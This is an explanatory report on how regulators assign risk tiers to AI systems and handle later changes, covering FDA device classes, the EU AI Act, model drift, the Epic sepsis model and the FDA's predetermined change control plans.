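# Risk tiers for AI systems that change after they are classified

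## How risk tiers are assigned and how software changes afterwards

A risk tier is a category that determines how strict a product's rules are. Tongue depressors and pacemakers are both medical devices under US law, but a pacemaker's maker has to submit clinical data and wait for approval, while a tongue depressor's maker mostly has to register, list the product and label it properly. Governments now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. They usually assign a system's tier before anyone sells or uses it, based mainly on its intended purpose, the use its provider states for it (US device law says "intended use").

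AI systems fit this scheme awkwardly because few stay the same after they are classified. Developers retrain them or replace the underlying model, customers use them for new purposes, and the patients or job applicants the systems assess change too. A regulator needs some way to notice these changes and judge whether they matter.

The argument for risk tiers is mostly that regulators have limited attention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argues in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that heavier oversight than a device needs adds cost, keeps patients waiting and takes staff away from high-risk or novel products. Tiers also let makers find out in advance which tests they will have to pay for.

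### The FDA's three classes

The FDA's current system dates from 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments. Regulatory control increases from Class I to Class III. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, most Class I devices need no premarket review (a check before the product goes on sale), most Class II devices need a "510(k)" notification, and most Class III devices need premarket approval, or PMA.

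The maker must prove different things under each route. In a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. In a PMA, the maker must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. The FDA reserves that route for devices that lighter controls cannot make safe enough and that sustain life, do much to prevent serious harm to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk. Another route, De Novo, is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products of the same type can use that device as their predicate.

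The FDA assigns a class to each type of device, not to each product. When it learns something worrying about a type, it can move the whole type into Class III and require PMAs. Since 1976 the FDA has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 84% of them since 2012. Separately, the FDA expects a new 510(k) when a maker changes what a device is for, or modifies it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, whether for better or worse.

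### The AI Act's categories

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in every sector and sorts it mainly by use. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products.

| Category | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition in workplaces and schools; "nudification" apps | Ban | February 2025 for eight practices; December 2026 for the ninth, nudification and child abuse material |
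| High-risk | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Duties on risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight and accuracy | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Users must learn that they are dealing with a machine; deepfakes need labels | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters; AI in video games | No specific rules | – |
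| General-purpose models | The models underneath many chatbots | Transparency and copyright duties; for models with "systemic risk", a duty to assess and reduce it | August 2025 |

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which places the system on the market. The provider takes the system through premarket review, which EU law calls a conformity assessment. It must then do post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about the system in use and acting on that evidence. The deployer, which uses the system, must keep a human in charge and watch how the system performs.

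### Six ways to change after classification

Regulators have tended to divide AI models into two sorts. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately updates it, and an adaptive model goes on learning from data after release. Nearly everything on the US medical market is locked. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, a proposal for software to govern model updates, note that such devices are generally locked once on sale. But locking a model rules out only one of the ways in which a system can depart from what the regulator classified:

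- Retraining. The maker fits the model again on more or newer data. In a research demonstration, Afdideh and colleagues retrained a model that predicts sepsis after adding records from another hospital. Its sensitivity (the share of septic patients it flags) rose from 75.3% to 80.9%, and its specificity (the share of other patients it rightly leaves alone) fell from 92.9% to 88.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a false alarm costs.
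- Continued learning. An adaptive model changes in use, without a new release. A video site's recommender that updates itself on viewers' clicks is an everyday case. It offers more of what people pick, and they pick from what it offers, a feedback loop that Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe as reinforcing the preferences users already had.
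- Replacement of the underlying model. Suppose a firm has built a customer-service assistant on another company's general-purpose model, and the supplier moves all its customers to a successor. The firm's own code is the same as before, but most of what determines the answers is new.
- New settings or tools. A maker can lower the score at which a diagnostic model raises an alarm, so that it catches more disease and also alarms more healthy people. A company can give a chatbot that only answered questions the power to send emails or make payments.
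- A new use. An employer takes a chatbot that answered applicants' questions and has it rank their CVs. Under the AI Act the system goes from the transparency category to high-risk.
- Drift with no update. Here performance changes because the data or the surroundings do. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review from an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator hosted, cite an evaluation of an AI system for breast screening. A software update to the mammography machine subtly altered the images. The AI model stayed the same, yet the share of women it would have called back for further tests tripled.

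The changes in this list can affect whether a system's tier still fits and whether the evidence about the system still holds. If the tier no longer fits, the remedy is reclassification, which moves the system to another tier. Outdated evidence calls for reassessment, which means examining the evidence again without changing the tier. The recruitment chatbot changes tier on the day the employer repurposes it, even if it writes just as well as it did the day before. The breast-screening system kept its purpose and its tier was not in doubt, but the accuracy figures behind it no longer described its performance.

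Tiers are based on intended purpose, so a system can get much worse and stay in the same tier. Retraining and drift therefore mostly call for reassessment. A replacement model or a new tool may call for both reassessment and reclassification, since the system may now do things that nobody tested and that its stated purpose does not cover. EU law treats a system as new after a large enough unplanned change, called a "substantial modification", while the FDA lets makers agree some future changes with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

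### A worked example of drift

If a locked test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% is used on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease, it flags 80 of the 100 who are ill. It also flags 45 of the 900 who are well, or 5%. Of the 125 alarms, 80 are correct, or 64%.

Now let the disease become rarer, so that only 2% of the next 1,000 patients have it. The test flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 49 of the 980 who are well. Of 65 alarms, 16 are correct, or about 25%. In general:

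share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The reason is easier to see with odds. An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of disease by 16, which is 0.80 divided by 0.05. If the odds start at 1 to 9, an alarm raises them to 16 to 9. If they start at 1 to 49, it raises them only to 16 to 49.

The code has not changed, and neither have sensitivity and specificity, the two figures the maker would have put in its application. (In real tests, both often shift when the mix of patients does.) A monitoring scheme that tracked only those figures would detect no problem. But most alarms used to be genuine and three in four are now false, so the doctors on the ward may start to ignore them. The test also now misses 4 patients in every 1,000 instead of 20, because fewer are ill. Whether the evidence "still holds"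 depends on which of these numbers the original decision was based on.

Rotalinti and colleagues call this kind of change target drift, meaning that the outcome the model predicts has become more or less common. They distinguish it from covariate drift, in which the inputs change, as with the mammography images, and from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, for instance because doctors adopt a new threshold for diagnosing diabetes. These kinds of drift often occur together. COVID-19 vaccination, for example, reduced the number of cases and also changed how likely an infection was to kill. A drop in accuracy alone does not show which kind of drift caused it, and the group considers it an unsolved problem to determine how much each of several causes contributed. They judge how urgently to act by the drift's speed, size and cause and the harm it could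 do, so a small shift in a triage tool can matter more than a large one in a screening aid.

### The update problem

A regulator that has found a medical algorithm safe and effective must decide whether to authorise only the version it examined or also let the algorithm keep adapting to new conditions. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) calls this the "update problem".

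Locking gives up much of what makes machine learning useful. The same four scholars explain why in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020). If every change is likely to need another round of review, makers have reason to leave their products alone. Review costs money, and a request to update also suggests that the version on sale is deficient, which is awkward if the FDA then refuses the request or takes a long time to decide. But a device that adapts freely may produce outputs that differ from those the regulator expected when approving it, as Solaiman (2025) points out in *From Bench to Bedside*.

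Gerke and colleagues show how reviewing each update on its own merits can miss problems that arise when people use the software. Their example, from an FDA discussion paper, is a program that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen and warns of a coming crisis. After the maker retrains it, the program has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but it can now give its warning 15 minutes before the crisis begins, which the old version could not. The new version is better when judged as software alone, but staff may hurry to a patient who looks fine, come to doubt the alarms and start to discount them. Finding out whether this happens requires testing the program together with the people who use it. There is a precedent in the computer-aided reading of mammograms, which the US government's health insurance programmes encouraged financially in the early 2000s. A later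 study found that physicians did no better with it, and in some ways did worse.

The surroundings can also change while the model stays locked, so Babic and colleagues argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive misses the central risks. They wanted regulators to monitor devices continuously in use and put less effort into advance plans for future changes. Gerke and colleagues recognise that this "system view", applied fully, might mean authorising a device hospital by hospital and treating each authorisation as provisional. They concede that no regulator has the expertise, money or political backing for that, so they propose more modest steps such as fuller testing with real users, compulsory training and periodic inspection.

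Their diagnosis has held up better than their remedy. The FDA went on to build its policy around the advance plans that they had wanted to play down, and continuous monitoring needs data that the agency's main safety database does not supply. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 adverse-event reports to 823 AI devices for 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the events. None of the reports gave the event's location. The form's categories are "malfunction", "injury" and "death". A gradual loss of accuracy fits none of these, so the fall from 64% to 25% in the example above would probably never have appeared in the database.

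### The complexity critique

These authors would keep the risk classes and object to what happens after authorisation. Paz (2025) argues more radically, in the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, that fixed categories are the wrong instrument. Paz draws on complex systems theory, in which outcomes arise from the interaction of many parts and no part explains them alone. On this view, risk is not an attribute of a piece of software. A low-risk system can become high-risk with no technical change, because deployers' incentives shift or because someone plugs it into a longer chain of decisions. Companies also react to the categories. They can split a product into modules or rebrand it to stay under a threshold, and harm then moves to places where regulators look less. Paz argues that finer categories would not help because they repeat the same mistake, and that regulators should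 instead map the whole arrangement: who takes part, where decisions fall, whose incentives conflict, and which feedback loops make harm worse.

The claim that risk can change without technical change is sound, as the recruitment chatbot illustrates. The claims about evasion are plausible but rest more on general theory than on documented cases. In practice, a maker can learn from a category which tests it must pass before it may sell, but cannot learn this from a map of incentives. The categories are also not quite as fixed as the critique implies, given the FDA's 1,758 barred predicates and the new prohibition in the AI Act. They still change slowly compared with products. The package of amendments that contained the new ban took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while a supplier can replace a product's underlying model overnight.

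Kolt and colleagues use the same theory to make a narrower argument that is more useful to a regulator. A small defect in a general-purpose model can spread to everything built on it, so products that look unrelated may fail at the same time. A tier that describes one product at a time will not capture this risk. They also observe that the AI Act allows changes to its list of high-risk uses without making clear what information would justify adding or removing a use. They do not think this is necessarily a fault, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail and an open standard leaves officials room to respond. But they want officials to use that room early. Where a failure could spread quickly through connected systems, the harm from waiting multiplies, while the burden of extra safeguards is only additive. They therefore want regulators to act on interim test results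 instead of waiting for complete ones.

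## A hospital sepsis model whose performance shifted without an update

The output of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals use, changed sharply within a month although its maker had changed nothing. The model is meant to identify patients who are about to develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Doctors have to treat sepsis quickly, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018.

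The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item from the patient's record by a weight and turns the total into a probability. The weights stayed the same after release, so the model was locked. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan hospital's clinical AI committee, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

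Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. Michigan chose 6, and many others chose 5 or 6. Thresholds that low cause many false alarms. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, a patient who just reached 6 would have only a 6% chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours.

Hospitals adopted the model without FDA review. The FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool in 2024, a different product made by the Chicago company Prenosis. MedTech Dive noted at the time that hospitals were already using early-detection tools the agency had never reviewed.

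### Accuracy before the pandemic

With no regulator checking Epic's figures, a hospital had to trust them or run its own test. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran one at Michigan. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Their published totals give this breakdown, with some cells filled in by subtraction:

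| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, and 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, and those are the patients an alert is supposed to help.

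The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A different alert threshold would not have closed the gap, because the AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh, a co-author, attributed most of the difference to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. It had therefore trained the model largely to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but considered its definition of little use on a ward.

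All of these hospitalisations came before COVID-19, so the model's poor accuracy at Michigan was not caused by the pandemic.

### April 2020

The hospital switched the alerts off three to four weeks after Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-signed, write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before March 2020, a fever on the ward was a fair sign of a bacterial infection. Afterwards it often meant COVID-19, but the model still gave it the same weight. This is concept drift, as described in the previous section, probably mixed with covariate drift because the patients had changed too.

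Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, of whom 953 (9%) set off an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, of whom 1,363 (21%) set off an alert. The number of patients fell by 35%, largely because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, while the number of alerts rose by 43%.

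Part of the rise from 9% to 21% comes from the smaller number of patients. If none of the patients missing from the wards would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, occurred either because the remaining patients were sicker or because COVID-19 was producing high scores in people without sepsis.

Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but the count is not enough to establish that, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the workload changed than that the model became less accurate. The difference may not have mattered much to the nurses, because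 hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and it did not necessarily suit a COVID-19 patient even when the alert was right.

The letter also describes the model as decommissioned, which sounds more final than it was. Michigan later turned the alerts back on and was still using the first version when it installed a successor in late 2024.

### Why the FDA played no part

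In April 2020, Epic had not altered the code and the hospital had not changed the threshold or the purpose, so nothing would have prompted a regulator to look again. Even an FDA-cleared version of the model could have gone through the whole episode without a filing, because there was no change to trigger a new 510(k). A surge of alerts, like a gradual loss of accuracy, also fits poorly into the categories on the FDA's adverse-event form.

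FDA review could have made more difference earlier. A reviewer might have asked why Epic relied on billing codes, or asked for results from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. But the FDA can only demand such evidence if the software is legally a medical device, and in 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026, the FDA sets out four conditions, all of which a product must meet to be excluded:

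1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA has changed how it interprets these conditions. In its 2022 guidance, it treated any risk score for a specific disease as failing the third condition, which would have made most prediction models devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the guidance went beyond the statute. The 2026 version drops the statement about risk scores, according to FDA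 Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The agency also now says it will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA still treats software for urgent uses as a device. At a public briefing in March 2026, the agency said it now considers urgency only under the fourth condition. A clinician who has to act at once has little time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to follow it blindly. One of the agency's examples is a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate this program as a device, but it does intend to regulate a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

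A score for sepsis in the next six hours looks much more like the second program, so on the FDA's current reasoning the Epic model should count as a device. The guidance is not binding, though, and it makes classification depend heavily on intended purpose. Of two products with the same inputs, one can be a device and the other not, because their makers say the scores cover different time periods. The likelihood that a model will drift is not a criterion in either the old test or the new one.

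### Version 2 and local training

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues describe how this worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in Massachusetts. Epic fixed the model's structure and list of inputs. The hospitals matched each input to an item in their records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. In 2024 they ran it for five and a half months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians.

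Two other studies tested the new version elsewhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed four health systems that had trained the model locally and were using it for real alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version, without local training, at three hospitals around Boston. The table gives results per hospital visit.

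| Study | Visits | Trained locally | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better, though most of its alerts are still false. On the same patients, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from local training, because no study in the table compares versions with and without it at the same hospital.

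The figures also depend heavily on how researchers count predictions and define sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues object that scoring a whole hospital stay by its highest score overstates the performance of a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they judged individual predictions instead, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced later alerts that would have mattered. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that kind of muting to spare staff. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same scores and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A regulator would have to settle on a definition and a way of counting before judging whether the model had got worse.

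Local training creates a further difficulty for any system that reviews a product once, because hospitals that buy the same product end up with different models. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Results from one hospital are therefore limited evidence of how the product will perform at another. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2.

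### Monitoring by hospitals

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor their own models. They recommend a committee of clinicians and technical staff, an easy way for front-line staff to report odd behaviour, and a checklist of changes to watch for. Some of these changes are dramatic, such as a new disease, but most are mundane. An update to the records software can redefine one of a model's inputs, and a change in what insurers pay for sepsis can alter how often doctors record it.

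Michigan's experience supports this advice up to a point. The nurses complained, a committee with the authority to act was already in place, and the alerts were off within a month of the first COVID-19 admission. A federal agency would be unlikely to move that fast. Mass General Brigham was more systematic, calculating the new model's AUC for every week of its silent test. It found no drift, but the test covered less than six months and no upheaval like that of 2020.

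But staff complaints reveal only excessive alerts, because nurses have no way of noticing the sepsis patients the model fails to flag. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan by going back through the records. If COVID-19 had made the model miss more patients instead of flagging more, staff might have noticed only that there were fewer alerts.

Once a sepsis model is in use, its alerts can make it appear more accurate than it is. Researchers usually identify sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and for cultures, the lab tests that look for bacteria. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a case that the model correctly predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived. They found no significant change, but they acknowledge that the problem has no standard solution.

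Small hospitals have too few sepsis cases to detect a decline in a model's performance quickly, and more staff would not solve this. The two smallest in the Mass General Brigham study, both "critical access" hospitals, had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. If a model there went from catching 60% of cases to catching 50%, each hospital would miss roughly one more patient a month, which would take a long time to distinguish from chance. Many hospitals do not check in the first place. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

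Pooling data from hospitals would help detect such changes. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients setting off alerts had risen from 9% to 15% by two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, at least a week before Michigan acted. Anyone collecting those counts centrally could have warned all the hospitals at once, including those with no AI committee. Someone would still have had to review patients' records to find out whether the alerts were wrong.

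## The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A company that changes a 510(k) device already on sale must file a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval. Companies apply these tests themselves, using FDA guidance, and record smaller changes in their own files.

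Under this default rule, a maker that retrained its model every three months might have to file four times a year. The maker can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application for the device. The plan lists future changes and how the maker will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan exactly.

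A PCCP authorises changes within a tier, so a Class II device with a plan is still in Class II after its tenth planned update. The plan specifies in advance how the maker will reassess each new version.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. In that proposal, a plan had two parts. The "pre-specifications" would describe the changes the maker expected, which could concern the model's performance, its inputs or, within limits, its intended use. The "algorithm change protocol" would explain how the maker would make and test those changes.

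Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The statute is stricter about intended use, because the device must stay within it after a planned change. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. If a change meets these conditions and is consistent with an authorised plan, the maker needs no supplement or new 510(k). The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

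Section 515C applies to all devices, with or without software. For AI devices, the FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It issued a new version under the same title (2025) in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the same three-part plan and, like the 2024 text, six worked examples. The FDA published a parallel draft for all devices in August 2024, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it for completion.

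The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not need a plan. But once the FDA has authorised one, a device that deviates from it is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only specific changes that the maker can test. It considers these kinds generally suitable:

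- Better measured performance, achieved by retraining on new data of the same type from the same population.
- New inputs or compatible equipment, such as another make of scanner.
- Use in a subgroup of the approved patients for whom the maker previously had too little data.

Next comes the modification protocol, which explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

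- Data management. The maker explains how it will collect new data and how it will establish the correct answer for each case, known as the reference standard. It must keep the test data away from the developers and should generally gather them at sites that supplied no training data.
- Retraining. The maker says which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. The trigger could be a date, a certain quantity of new data or evidence of drift.
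- Performance evaluation. The maker fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, and check that a gain in sensitivity has not cost too much specificity, or the reverse.
- Update procedures. The maker explains how it will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results. The FDA also suggests criteria for going back to the old version.

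The choice of reference standard can decide whether an update passes. The Epic model's measured accuracy varied with the definition of sepsis, so a maker free to choose its definition afterwards could make an update look better than it was. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The maker needs a new submission, even though retraining was on its list of planned changes.

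The last part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias. The maker assesses each change alone against the unmodified device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a retrained model might work well, and so might a new scanner, but the two might work badly together.

### The intensive-care monitor

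All six of the FDA's examples are hypothetical. One is an intensive-care program that sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable, much like the program in Gerke and colleagues' example.

The maker wants to retrain the model so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The maker would then:

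1. collect new recordings as the protocol prescribes, and set some aside for testing;
2. retrain the model on the rest;
3. show on the test recordings that the false-alarm rate is significantly lower and that sensitivity is still above 88%;
4. update the labelling, tell users about the change and document it in its own quality system.

The third step is harder than it looks, because a test on a limited number of patients gives only an estimate of sensitivity. To show that the true figure is above 88%, the maker needs the whole margin of error to lie above 88%. Taking the original's 90% as exact and using a standard 95% confidence interval, the lower limit is:

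lower limit = p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of emergencies the new version detected and n is the number of emergencies in the test. If the new version detected 900 out of 1,000, the lower limit is 88.1% and the update passes. If it detected 450 out of 500, also 90%, the lower limit is 87.4% and the update fails. A version that detected 89% would need a test with nearly 3,800 emergencies to pass.

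A maker with little data will therefore fail to get harmless updates through its own plan, and may be tempted to ask the FDA for a wider margin. Data can accumulate slowly. The two small Massachusetts hospitals in the previous section each had about nine sepsis cases a month, so either would need about nine years to supply 1,000 cases.

The FDA also describes a monitor update that the plan does not cover. As in Gerke and colleagues' example, retraining leaves the accuracy unchanged but lets the model predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no methods for testing such predictions.

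This addresses part of the problem with early alarms. But the FDA's reasoning depends heavily on the new claim. Suppose a retrained model gave fewer false alarms, kept its sensitivity and also sounded earlier, but the maker said nothing about the timing. It would meet both of the criteria in the example, and the nurses would still have to deal with the earlier alarms. A good protocol could prevent this. The FDA suggests that makers consider, among other questions, whether testing on stored data is enough or whether users need to try the new version.

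### Changes that need a new submission

The other examples draw the line in similar places:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A thermal camera; a version for patients to use themselves |
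| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at certain sites | The same retraining with a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Retraining to improve both sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Cancer imaging with a drug | Faster detection without dropping below set accuracy levels | Patients outside the intended population; a new dosing regimen |

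Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA thinks they should generally also keep it within its "indications for use", which state more specifically which condition the device addresses and in which patients. The agency finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new condition. It may allow minor additions to the indications, such as naming another device that works with this one.

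These limits explain why a plan cannot change a device's tier, which depends largely on what the device is for. If a maker wants to turn an aid for doctors into a tool for patients, it has to apply again, and any question about the device's class can be raised then.

Within the intended use, whether a change needs a submission depends more on whether the maker listed it in advance than on how risky it is. In the shoulder example, the software got better at examining children, who were already among the approved patients, but the maker still has to file because it had not listed that improvement. A riskier change could go through without a filing if the maker had listed it and the FDA had accepted the tests for it.

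A plan also does not oblige the maker to update anything, and the FDA does not count never using a plan as a deviation. If the first Epic sepsis model had been an authorised device with a plan that allowed retraining in response to drift, Epic could have retrained it during the pandemic without filing, as long as Epic had enough new data and the retrained model met the pass marks. Epic could also have left the model as it was. The FDA expects makers to monitor performance as they release planned updates, but a plan mainly permits changes. It does little about the risk that most worried Babic and colleagues, which is that the surroundings change while the software stays the same.

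### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's policy does not require a person to approve every update. In a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), officials confirmed that the policy covers both adaptive and generative models. The agency is cautious about automatic updates and will consider them case by case, weighing the device's risks and benefits and the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that makers set limits on how far the software may change itself, and urges them to discuss these plans with its reviewers before applying.

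A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals or for individual patients. The maker has to say which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should describe the version each user has. For example, the maker of the ventilator software in the table installs the retrained model only at the sites it suits.

The FDA can review one set of accuracy figures if every hospital uses the same model. A site-specific plan instead covers a separate model for each hospital, an approach used in the second version of the Epic sepsis model. Most of these models do not exist at the time of the review, so the FDA can assess only the method for producing and testing them. Its authorisation therefore depends much more on the protocol.

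### Failed tests and amended plans

If a new version fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and may not release the version under the plan. The maker may repeat the test, however, if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable when, for example, someone loaded the wrong files, but a maker that kept finding such causes could retest until a poor version passed by luck.

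The default rule applies if a maker still wants to release a failed version or make a change outside the plan. The maker usually needs a new submission, because the FDA intends plans only for changes important enough to need one without a plan.

Changing the plan generally requires a submission too. The FDA says it will focus on what is new, so if the device has changed little, it will mainly review the revised plan. Some 510(k) devices may qualify for a "special 510(k)", a route for changes to a maker's own product when established methods can evaluate them. That route is generally unsuitable for adding a plan to a device that never had one. At the webinar, two participants asked about adding plans to devices that were already cleared, and officials told both that they would have to file a new submission.

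The FDA authorises a plan for a specific version of a device. If the maker makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to include the plan in its new submission and have it authorised again. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan during the original review, the FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The maker can then sell the device but has to follow the default rule for updates.

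### What users are told

The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the maker should describe what changed, the data behind the change and how well the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes before making them, since users might think the device already has them.

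The public summary of the FDA's decision should outline the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements. Makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so outsiders may not see the whole plan.

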